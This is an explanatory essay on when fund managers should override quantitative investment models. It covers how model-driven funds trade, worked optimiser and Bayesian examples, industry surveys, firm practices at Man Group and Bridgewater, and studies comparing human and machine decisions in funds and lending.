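# When a portfolio manager should override an investment model

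## How a model-driven fund makes decisions and where people intervene

A model-driven fund is an investment fund whose trades come mainly from a computer model that follows fixed rules. The industry also calls these funds systematic or quantitative, and calls the people who run them quants. In a discretionary fund, people choose most of the trades, based on company accounts, talks with management and their own reading of the economy. The manager of a model-driven fund usually keeps some power to block a trade, change its size, reduce the fund's risk or switch the model off. An override is any such action that makes the portfolio differ from what the model would have held.

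The case for models is largely that they can handle many calculations and apply rules consistently. Fabozzi, Focardi and Jonas (2008) point out in *Challenges in Quantitative Equity Management* that measuring how 90 stocks move together takes 4,005 separate correlations. But analysts estimate financial models from noisy past data that hold little information, often with simple linear regressions, rather than deriving them from laws of nature. A model can fail because the economy changed or because its builders overlooked something. A person may understand a change in the economy long before it shows up in the model's estimates. Whether managers earn anything by acting on that kind of knowledge is an empirical question.

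### One stock, from data to trade

Fabozzi and colleagues divide a model-driven process into an input system, a forecasting engine and a portfolio construction engine. A risk model feeds the portfolio construction engine, and traders or trading programs make the resulting trades. A hypothetical $1 billion fund that follows several hundred companies can illustrate each stage. The fund has $15 million, or 1.5 percent of its money, in shares of one of these companies, which makes industrial pumps.

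**Data.** The fund's computers load prices, company accounts, analysts' estimates and perhaps text such as news reports. A person can correct the entries. Suppose the pump maker sold a factory and the data supplier recorded the one-off gain as ordinary profit. The shares would then look cheaper than they are, and the mistake would affect every later stage.

The forecasting engine turns the data into an expected return for each stock. The fund is looking for alpha, the return beyond what the portfolio's exposure to known risks, such as a rise in the whole market, would explain. Suppose the engine forecasts an alpha of 2 percent for the pump maker over the next year. Researchers will have chosen the forecasting rule partly because of its backtest, a simulation of what the rule would have earned on past data. Backtests tend to overstate how well a rule will perform, because a researcher who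 tries enough rules will find one that worked by luck, and because knowledge of later events can leak into the test. At this stage a manager can raise or lower the 2 percent, or change how much weight the engine gives to one of its inputs, which alters the forecast for every stock.

A second model, the risk model, estimates how much each stock's return varies and how far stocks rise and fall together. It separates the swings that the pump maker shares with its market and industry from those specific to the company. In this example, the company-specific part has a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns) of 25 percent. People can intervene here as well. One manager told Fabozzi and colleagues that the firm allowed itself some freedom only on risk and left the forecasting model alone.

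**Portfolio construction.** Now the fund has to weigh the forecast against the risk and against the trading cost, which includes commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the price movement that the fund's own order causes. Some funds use a rule of thumb: buy a fixed fraction of the stocks with the highest forecasts, sell short a fixed fraction of those with the lowest, and limit how many names may change on one date. Others use an optimiser, a program that searches for the most favourable set of weights. For a single stock whose own risk is unrelated to the other holdings, a simple version finds the weight *w* that maximises

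α*w* − ½λσ²*w*² − *c*|*w* − *w*₀|

Here α is the forecast alpha, σ the volatility, *c* the cost per dollar traded, *w*₀ the present weight, and λ the fund's aversion to risk. The best weight is (α − *c*)/λσ² if the fund is buying and (α + *c*)/λσ² if it is selling. When the present weight lies between those two values, a trade would cost more than it gains, so the holding stays as it is. With λ at 16 and a cost of 0.2 percent, λσ² is 1 and the two values are 1.8 and 2.2 percent. The present weight of 1.5 percent is below both, so the optimiser outputs an order to buy $3 million of shares, which raises the weight to 1.8 percent.

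**Order and execution.** The order joins a list, and a trader or a program splits it into small pieces to limit its effect on the price. This is the last point at which a manager can block or resize the trade. At any stage, a manager can also pause the model, replace it, or cut total risk by shrinking every position.

These powers differ a good deal in what they do to the same holding:

| What the manager does | Order in the pump maker | Weight afterwards |
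|---|---|---|
| Lets the model's trade through | Buy $3 million | 1.8% |
| Vetoes the trade | None | 1.5% |
| Halves the order | Buy $1.5 million | 1.65% |
| Halves the forecast alpha, to 1% | Sell $3 million | 1.2% |
| Cuts every target position by a quarter | Sell $1.5 million | 1.35% |
| Pauses the model | None, in this or any other stock | 1.5% |

Halving the forecast turns a purchase into a sale, rather than just halving the trade, so a manager who edits forecasts needs to know how the optimiser will respond. Changing a forecast and changing a position both count as adjustments, because the manager keeps the model. A veto has side effects too, because if the optimiser chose pump shares partly to balance another position, the fund is left with a risk that the purchase would have offset. A pause is also a position, because the fund keeps its existing holdings while the forecasts change.

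### How funds measure the result

People arguing about overrides usually cite three measures. The Sharpe ratio is the fund's average return above cash, divided by the volatility of that excess return. The information ratio is the fund's average return above a benchmark, such as a stock index, divided by the volatility of the difference. A fund that beats its index by an average of 2 percent a year, with a volatility of 4 percent in the difference, has an information ratio of 0.5. Drawdown is the fall in a portfolio's value from its last peak, so a fund that climbs from $100 to $120 and then drops to $90 is in a drawdown of 25 percent.

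Whether an override looks good can depend on the measure used. Suppose cash paid 3 percent and a model would have earned 8 percent with 10 percent volatility, for a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The manager cut risk, and the fund earned 6 percent with 5 percent volatility. The clients made less money, but the Sharpe ratio rose to 0.6.

### Oversight and overlay

In the example of the pump maker and its factory sale, an analyst spots the error and corrects the profit figure. The forecast alpha falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, and the fund sells $3 million of shares. If the data had been right, but the manager believed demand for pumps was weakening and lowered the forecast to 1 percent by hand, the fund would have made the same sale. The analyst's correction is oversight, which means checking that the model's data and orders make sense without forming a rival forecast. If the manager regularly makes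 changes to the model's portfolio based on his or her own forecasts, those changes are an overlay.

At the firms Fabozzi and colleagues interviewed, oversight mostly meant catching what the model could not take into account. Staff checked that the numbers made sense and that no buy order went out for a company facing news or rumours that the data did not reflect. They checked large positions more closely. One head of quantitative equity said that decision making was 95 percent model-driven, but that people looked over the trading list and could pull a trade. Some firms used software to scan the news and flag companies. Other quants called an analyst who knew the company, either before every trade or only before the largest ones, depending on the firm.

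Overlay and oversight are a little harder to separate than one interviewed manager suggested when they said, "Overlay is additive and can be detrimental; oversight is neither." Another source gave the example of a model that suggests buying a German bank when the firm's analyst knows that German banks hold a lot of American subprime mortgage debt. Using a fact that the model lacks sounds like oversight, but concluding that the fact outweighs everything in the model's forecast is itself a forecast. Oversight is clearest when the fact settles the matter, as it does when a profit figure is wrong.

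Fabozzi and colleagues list four ways of combining models with judgment. In model oversight, the manager steps in only in limited cases, such as a large or complex trade. In screening, a model narrows the field and a person picks from what remains, which makes the fund closer to a discretionary fund with a computer aid. Managers can also build judgment into the model through its risk settings or Bayesian priors. In overriding, in the narrow sense, managers replace the model's forecast with their own.

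The Bayesian route needs some explaining. A prior is a probability that someone assigns to a hypothesis before looking at the data, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising it afterwards:

P(H | data) = P(data | H) × P(H) / P(data)

Suppose a firm has two models of the pump maker. Model A gives an alpha of 2 percent and model B gives minus 1 percent, and the manager puts 70 percent confidence in A and 30 percent in B. The blended forecast is 1.1 percent. The next year's data are twice as likely under B as under A. Confidence in A falls to about 54 percent, and the blended forecast drops to about 0.6 percent if the models' alphas are unchanged. The manager's opinion counts, but data can reduce its influence, and the firm has a written record of how much weight it had. The difficulty, as Fabozzi and colleagues say, is choosing the initial 70 percent. Bayes' theorem keeps a set of judgments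 consistent but doesn't help the manager form them, least of all for rare events. Averaging the manager's forecast with the model's at the end of the process has a related problem, because people find it hard to match the size of their forecasts to the model's scale.

### What managers said in 2008 and 2010

The same study has the most detailed early figures on how much discretion quants allowed. It drew on interviews and a survey of 31 asset managers, 15 in the United States and 16 in Europe. Two-thirds of the managers had model-driven processes that left only 5 to 10 percent of the process to discretion or oversight.

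Fabozzi and colleagues also asked participants whether the most effective process for managing a stock portfolio combines quantitative tools with a fundamental overlay, which draws on the study of individual companies. Of the 31 who answered, 68 percent (about 21 people) disagreed, 26 percent (about 8) agreed and 6 percent had no opinion. Most of the consultants and fund-rating firms interviewed sided with the majority. One consultant argued that once a model has proved stable, human changes bring in emotion, and that a firm that sees a weakness should improve the model. The minority replied that some information is hard to code, and one source gave the yen–dollar exchange rate as an example. Another argument for overlays was that a pure model spreads its money over many small bets, so it cannot win very much on any of them, and that a person may be better placed to decide when a bet should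 be larger.

Two years later the answer seemed to have reversed. In 2010 Nomura, the Japanese financial group, asked a conference audience, "Does a discretionary overlay have a place in the quant investment process?" and 79 percent said yes. In the same poll, 73 percent expected a general move towards styles that combine judgment with quantitative inputs.

The two results are compatible because the 2008 statement made a stronger claim. Agreeing with it meant believing that a process with an overlay beats every other kind, whereas a yes in 2010 meant only that an overlay is useful somewhere. A manager who runs a strict model but pulls trades when a takeover rumour breaks could disagree with the first and say yes to the second, especially as a respondent might well count a takeover veto as a "discretionary overlay". The respondents were also different people, and the scales on Nomura's charts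 imply fewer than about 30 of them. Both polls recorded beliefs rather than returns, and although opinion may have shifted between 2008 and 2010, they cannot establish that it did.

Among the 2008 participants, 38 percent thought that most quantitative stock processes were moving towards full automation, and another 38 percent thought they were not.

### How large firms describe the human role in 2026

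Large firms now describe their practices mostly in interviews, conference remarks and legal disclosures. These statements show what a firm wants clients and regulators to believe about its controls, but they give less detail about its daily habits.

Man Group, a London-listed manager with large quantitative businesses, has given the fullest account of how a model-driven fund makes decisions. In an interview with AI Street, *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*, senior portfolio manager Ziang Fang describes a system of AI agents that propose trading signals, code them and run the backtests. Each idea must start from a stated hypothesis with an economic rationale, and nobody may change the hypothesis once the backtest begins. If a signal turns out to predict the opposite of the hypothesis, neither a researcher nor the AI may flip its sign and keep it. People review every step, developers read the code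 line by line, and an investment committee decides whether to approve the signal. Monitoring tools then compare its live performance with the research results.

Gary Collier, Man Group's chief technology officer, said in a July 2026 conversation that 15 or 20 models that originated with AI had passed the human committee and qualified to trade clients' money (The Transcript Desk, *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*). He added that the firm must be able to explain every trade, and that "the AI did it" would not be an acceptable answer.

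In these accounts, the main human decision is about the model and comes before the first trade. Scale is probably one reason. According to FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026), Man Group trades around $9 trillion a year across all its businesses, or about $36 billion each working day. No committee could review each order at that volume. Neither Fang nor Collier gave a figure for how often staff veto a trade once a model is live.

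Bridgewater, the American hedge fund firm, uses two methods side by side. Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* describes the older one as an "expert system" in which computers apply rules of cause and effect that people worked out. The newer one is an artificial investor, AIA, that already manages billions of dollars. According to Bridgewater's January 2026 summary of a magazine article, people train the machine that determines the rules in AIA, while in the other strategies AI helps people turn their own intuition into rules. People's role in AIA seems to be mainly to control risk. In September 2026 Bridgewater described AIA as having "human-driven risk controls", and when the firm was planning its AI fund, The Wealth Advisor reported that people would keep control of risk management and hold a manual "kill switch".

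Accounts differ on whether someone at Bridgewater also approves individual trades. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from the McCombs School of Business, says the firm's dashboards require a portfolio manager to sign off on any trade the system suggests. But Bridgewater reserves the right in its risk disclosure to use AI tools directly for investment and allocation decisions, once it has judged the use and the oversight consistent with its obligations. The two statements may concern different systems. Where they conflict, the firm's disclosure is the better guide to what it permits.

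At Citadel, another large American hedge fund firm, the known guidance covers discretionary teams and reverses the roles, with the person proposing ideas and AI checking them. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, relaying an October 2026 Business Insider report, reports that the firm encourages its fundamental investors to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, but discourages them from letting it form the investment thesis. This is little evidence of how Citadel's quantitative teams treat their models' orders. At the same conference, Man Group's chief investment officer, Greg Bond, warned of "cognitive surrender", meaning staff relying too heavily on what AI produces.

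BNP Paribas Asset Management's *Quant investing in 2026* gives the plainest advice against overrides. People at the firm design the models, choose between techniques and guard against rules that fit the past too closely, and the firm insists that AI does not pick its stocks. But once a model has passed thorough testing, the firm says the key is to trust it and avoid emotional intervention when markets are under stress.

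Practice is probably looser than that. CFA Institute's *Bridging the Fundamental–Quant Divide* (2022), a blog post from the investment analysts' professional body, argued that few quantitative strategies run entirely by computer from day to day, and that people often override the model or at least update it regularly. The post came from a company that sells analysis of managers' decisions and so has an interest in finding decisions to analyse. It complained that quants test their algorithms thoroughly but tend not to test their own interventions in the same way, which is still a fair criticism to put to any firm that lets people veto its model.

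## What fund and account records show about human discretion

Measuring the effect of an override requires records of both what the model would have held and what the portfolio held after someone changed it. Few firms publish both. The closest example with real money comes from an American investment service whose clients could either follow a stock-picking formula or choose among its picks themselves.

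### Accounts where people altered a model's picks

In 2005, Joel Greenblatt, a New York fund manager, published what he called a magic formula for choosing stocks. It ranks companies by earnings yield (earnings per share divided by the share price) and by return on capital (profit relative to the money invested in the business), adds the two ranks, and picks the companies with the best totals. His firm, Formula Investing, later offered clients two kinds of account. In a professionally managed account, the firm bought and sold top-ranked stocks at set intervals and used no judgment. In a self-managed account, clients chose from the same list and decided when to trade, though the firm encouraged them to hold at least 20 stocks and reminded them when to trade.

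Greenblatt (2012), in *Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market*, compared the accounts over their first two years, starting in 2009. After expenses, the professionally managed accounts, which followed the formula, returned 84.1 percent and the self-managed accounts returned 59.4 percent. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned 62.7 percent.

Greenblatt blames four choices. Clients avoided companies with problems in the news, and so missed many of the biggest winners. Many gave up on the formula after it had lagged the market for a while. Many also gave up after their accounts had lost money, even if the formula was losing less than the market. Clients also bought more after good periods. Those who gave up usually sold stocks without replacing them, held more cash or stopped updating the portfolio.

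Avoiding troubled companies works like a veto, and it may have failed because clients counted the same bad news twice. The formula favours companies whose shares are cheap, and shares are often cheap because investors already know about a problem. A client who struck out a company because of that problem was reacting to news that the share price already reflected.

The other three choices concern how much money to keep in the market, and when. Holding cash lowered returns because the market rose by 62.7 percent. An account that followed the formula exactly but kept about a quarter of its money in cash would have returned roughly 59 percent. Cash alone could explain the whole gap, and Greenblatt doesn't break it down by cause. His figures are better evidence against abandoning a strategy than against vetoing individual stocks.

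The comparison has other weaknesses. Clients chose their own type of account, and more than 90 percent chose the professionally managed one, so those who picked their own stocks were a self-selected minority. They were also retail clients rather than professional managers. In addition, Greenblatt was selling the service he was assessing.

Two years is also a short period. In a master's thesis, *Unravelling the magic of Magic Formula investing*, Kreft (2022) tested the formula on data from 1987 to 2021 and found that it produced alpha until 2009 but not afterwards. People have less to lose by departing from a formula that no longer produces alpha.

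Greenblatt adds that the best-performing self-managed account belonged to a client who bought stocks from the list and never traded again. He takes this as a sign that doing less is often better. But this is one account, chosen because it did well, and a client who stays fully invested tends to come out ahead when the market rises this much.

By contrast, Northern Trust Asset Management, an American firm, says its portfolio managers' decisions produced a third of the excess return of one 25-year-old strategy, which buys shares in small American companies. If the strategy beat its benchmark by 3 percentage points a year, those decisions would have added 1 point. Michael Hunstad, the firm's head of quantitative investing, gave Institutional Investor the firm's figure but no method for it. A sound calculation would need a shadow portfolio, a record of what the model would have earned if nobody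 had intervened.

It also matters which decisions Hunstad had in mind. He said that people can react to events such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes before the historical data reflect them. He also said that quantitative processes tend to trade as much as their limits allow, and that people are often better at judging whether a trade is worth its cost. If most of the third came from skipping expensive trades, it would be evidence that the model handled costs badly, but little evidence about whether managers can forecast better than the model.

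Robeco, a Dutch asset manager, described a narrower role for people in the same article. Its analysts review every purchase for its quantitative credit funds, which invest in company debt, and ask, "Did the model do anything stupid?" They look for risks that are hard to quantify, such as fraud and lawsuits, and don't recheck what the model already measures. Patrick Houweling, a lead portfolio manager there, put the human share of the process at 5 percent and said the model was right on average but poor with exceptions. This role is almost purely oversight, and it avoids the double counting that probably hurt Greenblatt's clients. Robeco gave no figure for how much the review adds to returns.

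### Adding analysts' opinions to an automated screen

Caner, Capponi and colleagues tested what happens when published human opinions enter an automated process in *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026). They built two AI screeners for the stocks in the S&P 500. In the first, ChatGPT wrote buying and selling rules based on a company's size, its accounting value relative to its share price, and its return over the past year. The second used FinBERT, a language model specialised in financial text, to judge whether recent news about a company was good or bad. Stocks selected by both screeners went to an optimiser.

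Caner and colleagues then added analysts as a further screener, using changes in the recommendations that brokerage analysts publish. They simulated each combination from October 2021 to April 2024, starting just after the training data of their ChatGPT version ended, so that the program could not know the outcomes. For most screens they tried 18 portfolios, which differed in how the optimiser estimated risk and what it aimed for. These are the best Sharpe ratios they found for each screen, after trading costs:

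| Who screened the stocks | Best Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.01 |
| Analysts | 0.19 |
| ChatGPT rules | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT rules and analysts | 0.37 |
| News model | 0.69 |
| News model and analysts | Below zero |
| Both AI screeners | 1.09 |
| Both AI screeners and analysts | 0.11 |

Caner and colleagues' detailed results on adding analysts are mixed, though they conclude that it consistently makes the results worse and blame the analysts' emotional and behavioural biases. Pairing analysts with the ChatGPT rules raised the Sharpe ratio in all the mean-variance portfolios, which seek the lowest risk for a set target return. In one of them it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, compared with 0.27 for the S&P 500. In the other types of portfolio, analysts added nothing.

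The voting rule may also explain part of the drop from 1.09 to 0.11. With two screeners, a stock needed both votes, but with three it needed only two. The analysts therefore could not remove a stock that both AI screeners had chosen. They could only add stocks that one had chosen and the other had not, and this looser filter might have hurt the results whoever held the third vote. Analysts had something closer to a veto when paired with a single AI screener, because a stock normally needed approval from both. In those pairings, analysts helped some of the portfolios built on the ChatGPT rules and did badly with the news model.

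The period covers only 31 months, and each figure in the table is the best of a set of portfolios, chosen after the results were in. Caner and colleagues also ran a newer version of ChatGPT from November 2023 to April 2024. The best Sharpe ratio fell from 8.16 to 1.39 when they added analysts' recommendations, but six monthly returns can't support much of a conclusion. A more basic problem is that the analysts never saw the AI's picks. The test shows that brokerage recommendations made a poor extra input in this period, but it doesn't cover a manager who looks at a proposed trade and knows a reason to stop it.

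### Comparing types of fund

Researchers have much more data on whole funds than on individual decisions, so most studies compare funds that rely on human judgment with funds that rely on models. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy clients, using a database of more than 9,000 funds that covered 1996 to 2014. The paper classed a fund as systematic if its description contained any of six terms, such as "algorithm", "model" or "system", and as discretionary otherwise.

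They calculated each group's alpha after fees, separately for equity funds and for macro funds, which bet on broad movements in currencies, interest rates and other markets. The appraisal ratio in the table is that alpha divided by the volatility of the returns that known risks don't explain.

| Type of hedge fund | Alpha per year | Appraisal ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 4.85% | 0.44 |
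| Discretionary macro | 1.57% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 1.11% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 1.22% | 0.25 |

The gap of 3.28 points between the macro groups has a t-statistic of only 1.66. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want a value of about 2 before they treat a difference as more than luck. For equity funds, the gap was 0.11 points in favour of discretionary funds, with a t-statistic of 0.11 in absolute value, so there was no sign of a real difference.

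Alpha varied far more within each group than between the groups, so an investor's choice of fund mattered much more than the choice between people and machines. A fund a quarter of the way from the top of its group had an alpha 5.9 to 10.5 points higher than one a quarter of the way from the bottom. When the article came out, three of its four authors worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds. They claimed only that investors had no good reason to avoid systematic funds, not that these funds are inherently better.

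One study of mutual funds was less favourable to machines. In *Do machines beat humans?*, Miguel and Chen (2021) concluded that machines have less skill than human managers. They followed 270 quantitative American stock funds between 2000 and 2019 to see whether good or bad performance lasted. Poor performance persisted about as much in quantitative funds as in other funds, but the best quantitative funds fell back more than twice as far as the best of the others.

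That conclusion goes a little far, because lasting success is not the same as a high average return. A fund can fall back sharply from a very good period and still be ahead overall. Miguel and Chen also counted a fund as quantitative only if it relied entirely on a model to decide what to buy and sell. If a manager used a model to narrow the field and then made the final choice, the fund counted as non-quantitative, so the human side of the comparison included some funds that combine models with judgment.

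Grobys, Kolari and Niang (2022), in *Man versus machine*, used finer categories and found the largest gap. According to Such Science, they studied 826 hedge funds that mainly traded North American shares, from September 2006 to January 2021. They sorted the funds into four groups by how much people took part in decisions: discretionary, systematic, combined, and funds using artificial intelligence and machine learning. The most automated funds beat those with the most human involvement by at least 0.5 percent a month, or about 6 percent a year. The combined group is the closest to a model with a manager who can intervene, but this result compares only the most and least automated groups.

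Automated funds may also have lost their lead. Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu examined 7,896 American hedge funds between 2005 and 2024 in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). According to NBER's summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), AI-driven funds beat other hedge funds by about 0.5 percent a month before 2017. After that, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for early adopters of AI. About 70 percent of the months that Grobys and colleagues studied came before 2017, so their average probably reflects past performance more than what automated funds earn now.

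### Why a gap between fund types does not measure an override

The effect of an override on a fund is the return the fund earned minus the return its model would have earned without the override. None of these comparisons includes the model's return without the override.

Comparing a systematic fund's return with a discretionary fund's doesn't show whether overriding a model helps. Suppose the systematic fund earned 5 percent last year and the discretionary fund earned 4 percent. The 5 percent already includes the effect of any changes the managers made to the model's trades. Those changes lowered the return by a point if the model alone would have earned 6 percent, but raised it by a point if the model would have earned 4 percent. The gap between the two funds is 1 point in both cases. The discretionary fund's record doesn't show the effect of overrides either, because its managers had no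 model portfolio to depart from.

Besides differing in who makes the decisions, fund types also trade different markets, charge different fees and take different amounts of risk. In the data from Harvey and colleagues, the unexplained part of returns was more than twice as volatile for systematic macro funds as for discretionary ones. The labels are also imprecise, because a fund with the word "model" in its description counts as systematic even if its manager vetoes trades every day.

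Chen, Sialm and Xu removed some of these differences by comparing AI-driven funds with other funds run by the same adviser. The AI-driven funds outperformed by about 0.35 percent a month, according to NBER. Because both funds belong to the same firm, a better research department or trading desk is a less likely explanation, which strengthens the case that the AI strategies themselves were good. But the other fund followed its own strategy, so the comparison doesn't show how the same AI model would have performed with human changes.

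Sahakian, Cuzzolin and Buczynski found in *Humans still outperform AI at making money in financial markets, STUDY shows* that the few AI-powered funds with public records had generally underperformed. They recommended that firms use AI for analysis but leave the final investment decision to a human team. However, those funds may have had weak models, and their returns don't show whether a person reviewing the same models' trades would have improved the results. Similarly, a firm can't justify a ban on vetoes by pointing out that automated funds have beaten discretionary ones.

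### Managers whose trades are hard to predict

In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) measured how much of a manager's trading a computer could have predicted. They used the holdings of 1,706 actively managed American stock funds from 1990 to 2023, or 5.4 million observations, each covering one stock in one fund in one quarter. For each observation, a program predicted whether the manager would buy more, sell some or hold over the next quarter. A change of less than 1 percent in the number of shares counted as a hold.

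The program was a type of neural network that learns from sequences. Cohen and colleagues gave it the fund's past positions, returns and money flowing in and out, along with data on each stock, interest rates and what similar funds were doing. They trained it on the first 20 quarters of each 28-quarter window and tested it on the last eight.

The program predicted 71 percent of the decisions correctly on average. Always guessing the manager's most common action would have been right 52 percent of the time, so the program's gain was 19 percentage points. Managers became easier to predict with longer tenure and when they ran more funds. They were harder to predict when they had more of their own money in the fund, and their trades were less predictable in their largest holdings than in smaller ones.

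Cohen and colleagues then asked whether predictability was related to returns, in three ways:

- **Funds.** They ranked funds each quarter by how predictable their trades had been. Over the next four quarters, the least predictable fifth beat similar funds by 0.36 percent and the most predictable fifth lagged them by 0.42 percent. The gap was 0.79 percent before rounding, with a t-statistic of 3.05.
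- **Positions within a fund.** Stocks for which the program had wrongly predicted the manager's action returned 7.98 percent a year, against 7.07 percent for those it had predicted correctly.
- **Stocks across all funds.** The fifth of stocks in which managers' actions were hardest to predict beat the easiest fifth by an annual rate of 4.24 percent in the following quarter.

Cohen and colleagues' program forecast what managers would do, not what stocks would earn. It never proposed a portfolio that a manager could accept or overrule, so a wrong prediction isn't an override. Cohen and colleagues theorize that skilled managers put more effort into work that a program can't copy. Under that theory, predictable trades may be routine and surprising ones may reflect judgment that pays, but the wrong predictions don't show that overriding a model pays.

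The results for individual positions have a further problem, because Cohen and colleagues averaged the stocks' returns regardless of what the manager had done with them. If a manager unexpectedly sold a stock and it then rose, the rise would increase the return on surprising positions even though the sale was a mistake. The fund-level gap avoids this problem because it uses the funds' later returns. It is the stronger evidence that less predictable managers perform better, but it is also the smallest of the three effects.

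Jonathan Reuter, a finance researcher at Boston College, questioned whether even that gap reflects skill. His *Discussion of Mimicking Finance* (2025) responded to an earlier version of the paper at a conference that December. He pointed out that predictability may depend on the kind of portfolio a fund holds or on how its investors behave. For example, funds with more volatile flows of investor money might trade more predictably and also earn less. A manager who drifts into a different investment style would be harder to predict, and might beat funds in the original category just because the new style was doing well.

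Reuter therefore suggested comparing alphas instead of returns relative to similar funds. The February 2026 version of the paper does this, and the gap stays between 0.78 and 0.82 percent. This answers much of the objection about style, at least for styles the standard risk measures capture, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about investor flows. Reuter wanted tests of skill to focus on trades managers chose freely, and Cohen and colleagues did not separate these from trades managers made because clients added or withdrew money.

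His other main point is that the 71 percent covers only the direction of trades, not their size or timing. A manager who adds 2 percent to a holding and one who doubles it both count as buyers, although the effect on the fund is very different. A program that predicts most trade directions couldn't necessarily do the same share of the manager's job.

### Funds that agree with machine-learning forecasts

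Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, trained a neural network to predict each American stock's return over the next quarter, using only information that was public at the time. The inputs included 94 characteristics of each company, more than 2 million company filings, 261,179 transcripts of earnings calls, and 697 million news articles. The researchers then scored each stock from −5 for the lowest predicted returns to +5 for the highest.

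They then measured how far the holdings of 5,024 mutual funds agreed with these scores, over about two decades to 2022. For each stock, they took the fund's weight minus the weight in its benchmark index, multiplied the difference by the score, and added up the results:

Alignment = Σ (fund weight − benchmark weight) × score

Suppose a fund holds 3 percent of its money in a pump company that makes up 1 percent of the benchmark and has a score of +5. The extra 2 percent adds 0.02 × 5, or 0.10. Owning none of a bank that makes up 2 percent of the benchmark and has a score of −4 adds another 0.08, because avoiding a stock with a poor forecast also counts as agreement. Holding 4 percent in the bank would subtract 0.08 instead.

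The tenth of funds that agreed most with the forecasts beat the tenth that agreed least by 2.4 to 3.0 percent a year after adjusting for risk. About half of that gap came from the funds that agreed most doing well, and half from those that agreed least doing badly. Hu and colleagues, who presented the study in June 2026, also reported estimates that account for a fund's fees, size, trading and past return. Those estimates imply a smaller gap of about 1.4 percent a year. The link between agreement with the forecasts and later returns was about five times as strong when market volatility was high as when it was low. That fits BNP Paribas Asset Management's advice against intervening when markets are under stress, although the study did not look at interventions.

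The researchers built the neural network themselves, and most of the funds probably had nothing like it. A stock picker who happened to like the same companies as the network would score as highly as a fund that ran its own machine-learning model. There is some evidence that the measure picks up real use of the technology. Funds that described themselves as using AI scored much higher than similar funds. Funds at companies with more AI specialists also scored higher, though that link was weaker. Funds that called themselves quantitative scored only a little higher.

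Hu and colleagues give part of the credit to managers, who they say combine machine learning with human expertise. Strategies that follow machine-learning forecasts usually trade a lot, which is expensive, yet the best-aligned funds traded less and had lower fees than the worst-aligned ones. The best-aligned funds also did well across different market conditions and investment styles. Hu and colleagues infer that skilled managers used the forecasts selectively and kept costs down. That is possible, but a patient stock picker who never used a machine-learning model would also trade little. The holdings don't show which trades a model proposed or which ones a manager changed, so the study can't separate the value of the managers' contribution from that of the forecasts.

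### How the two findings fit together

The two studies used computers for different jobs, so their findings are less contradictory than they first seem. One favours managers whom a computer can't copy, while the other favours those who agree with a computer.

| | Cohen and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The program predicts | The manager's next trade | The stock's next return |
| It learns from | The manager's past trades, among other data | Past returns and public information |
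| Funds that did better | The least predictable fifth | The most aligned tenth |
| Their lead over the opposite group | 0.79% over four quarters | 2.4–3.0% a year |

A manager can be hard to predict and still agree with good forecasts. Suppose a manager has bought more shares in the pump maker every quarter for three years. The program that studies habits will predict another purchase. If new filings and news point to falling profits, the program that forecasts returns will give the stock a low score. Selling would break the manager's habit and bring the manager closer to the forecast, and the studies link both behaviours to better funds.

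The findings are compatible, but they may describe different funds. Neither group of researchers ranked funds on both measures, which would be the direct test. There are some hints that the funds differ. Cohen and colleagues found that funds became less predictable as they traded more and charged higher management fees, while Hu and colleagues found that the best-aligned funds traded less and cost less than the worst-aligned ones. This comparison is loose because the first result describes changes within a fund over time and the second describes differences between funds. The sizes of the two gaps aren't comparable either, because a tenth of funds is a more extreme group than a fifth.

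Neither study supports overriding a good forecast just because the manager disagrees with it. Hu and colleagues' results are some evidence against doing so, because the funds that departed furthest from the forecasts did worst. Cohen and colleagues' results suggest testing whether a program can predict a manager's regular interventions from past behaviour. If it can, the firm could write them into the model as a rule and backtest them. Interventions that nobody could have predicted, such as blocking a purchase after a fraud comes to light, are harder to replace with a rule, but they may still be wrong.

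## What experiments in lending, advice and forecasting show

Fund records rarely show what a model would have done without its manager, but records at lenders and manufacturers often do. A lender's model recommends whether to approve each application, a loan officer accepts or changes the recommendation, and the borrower later repays or defaults. A manufacturer's model forecasts next month's sales, a planner adjusts the forecast, and the company then counts what it sold. These firms make thousands of similar decisions, so luck has less effect on their average results.

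Researchers can sometimes also assign loan applications at random to a person or a computer. The two groups of borrowers will then be alike on average, so a later difference in defaults probably comes from who made the decision. Nobody assigns funds to managers this way. Lending data still don't show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, or how a borrower would have managed with a smaller loan.

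### When people have the same facts as the model

In an experiment at a large German savings bank, bankers were in a position close to that of a portfolio manager who can veto a model. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues trained a neural network on about a million past personal loans. It predicted defaults from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan, and was right about 73 percent of the time on loans outside its training data. In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans from a set of 24. For each loan, they recommended whether to invest, saw the network's risk rating, and then made a final recommendation. They earned money for correct answers.

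The bankers' final recommendations matched the network's in 70 percent of cases, although the bankers saw only its risk rating. Their advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the network's. A gap at least this large would occur 23 percent of the time if the bankers made no difference to accuracy (p = 0.23).

Yang and colleagues' results are too imprecise to support their firm conclusion that giving bankers the final say does not compromise the quality of the advice. The results imply a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2, which makes a large improvement unlikely but can't rule out serious harm. The researchers would have needed roughly 140 bankers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true loss of 3 points. The interval also reflects only the differences between bankers, and another set of 24 loans might have given a different result.

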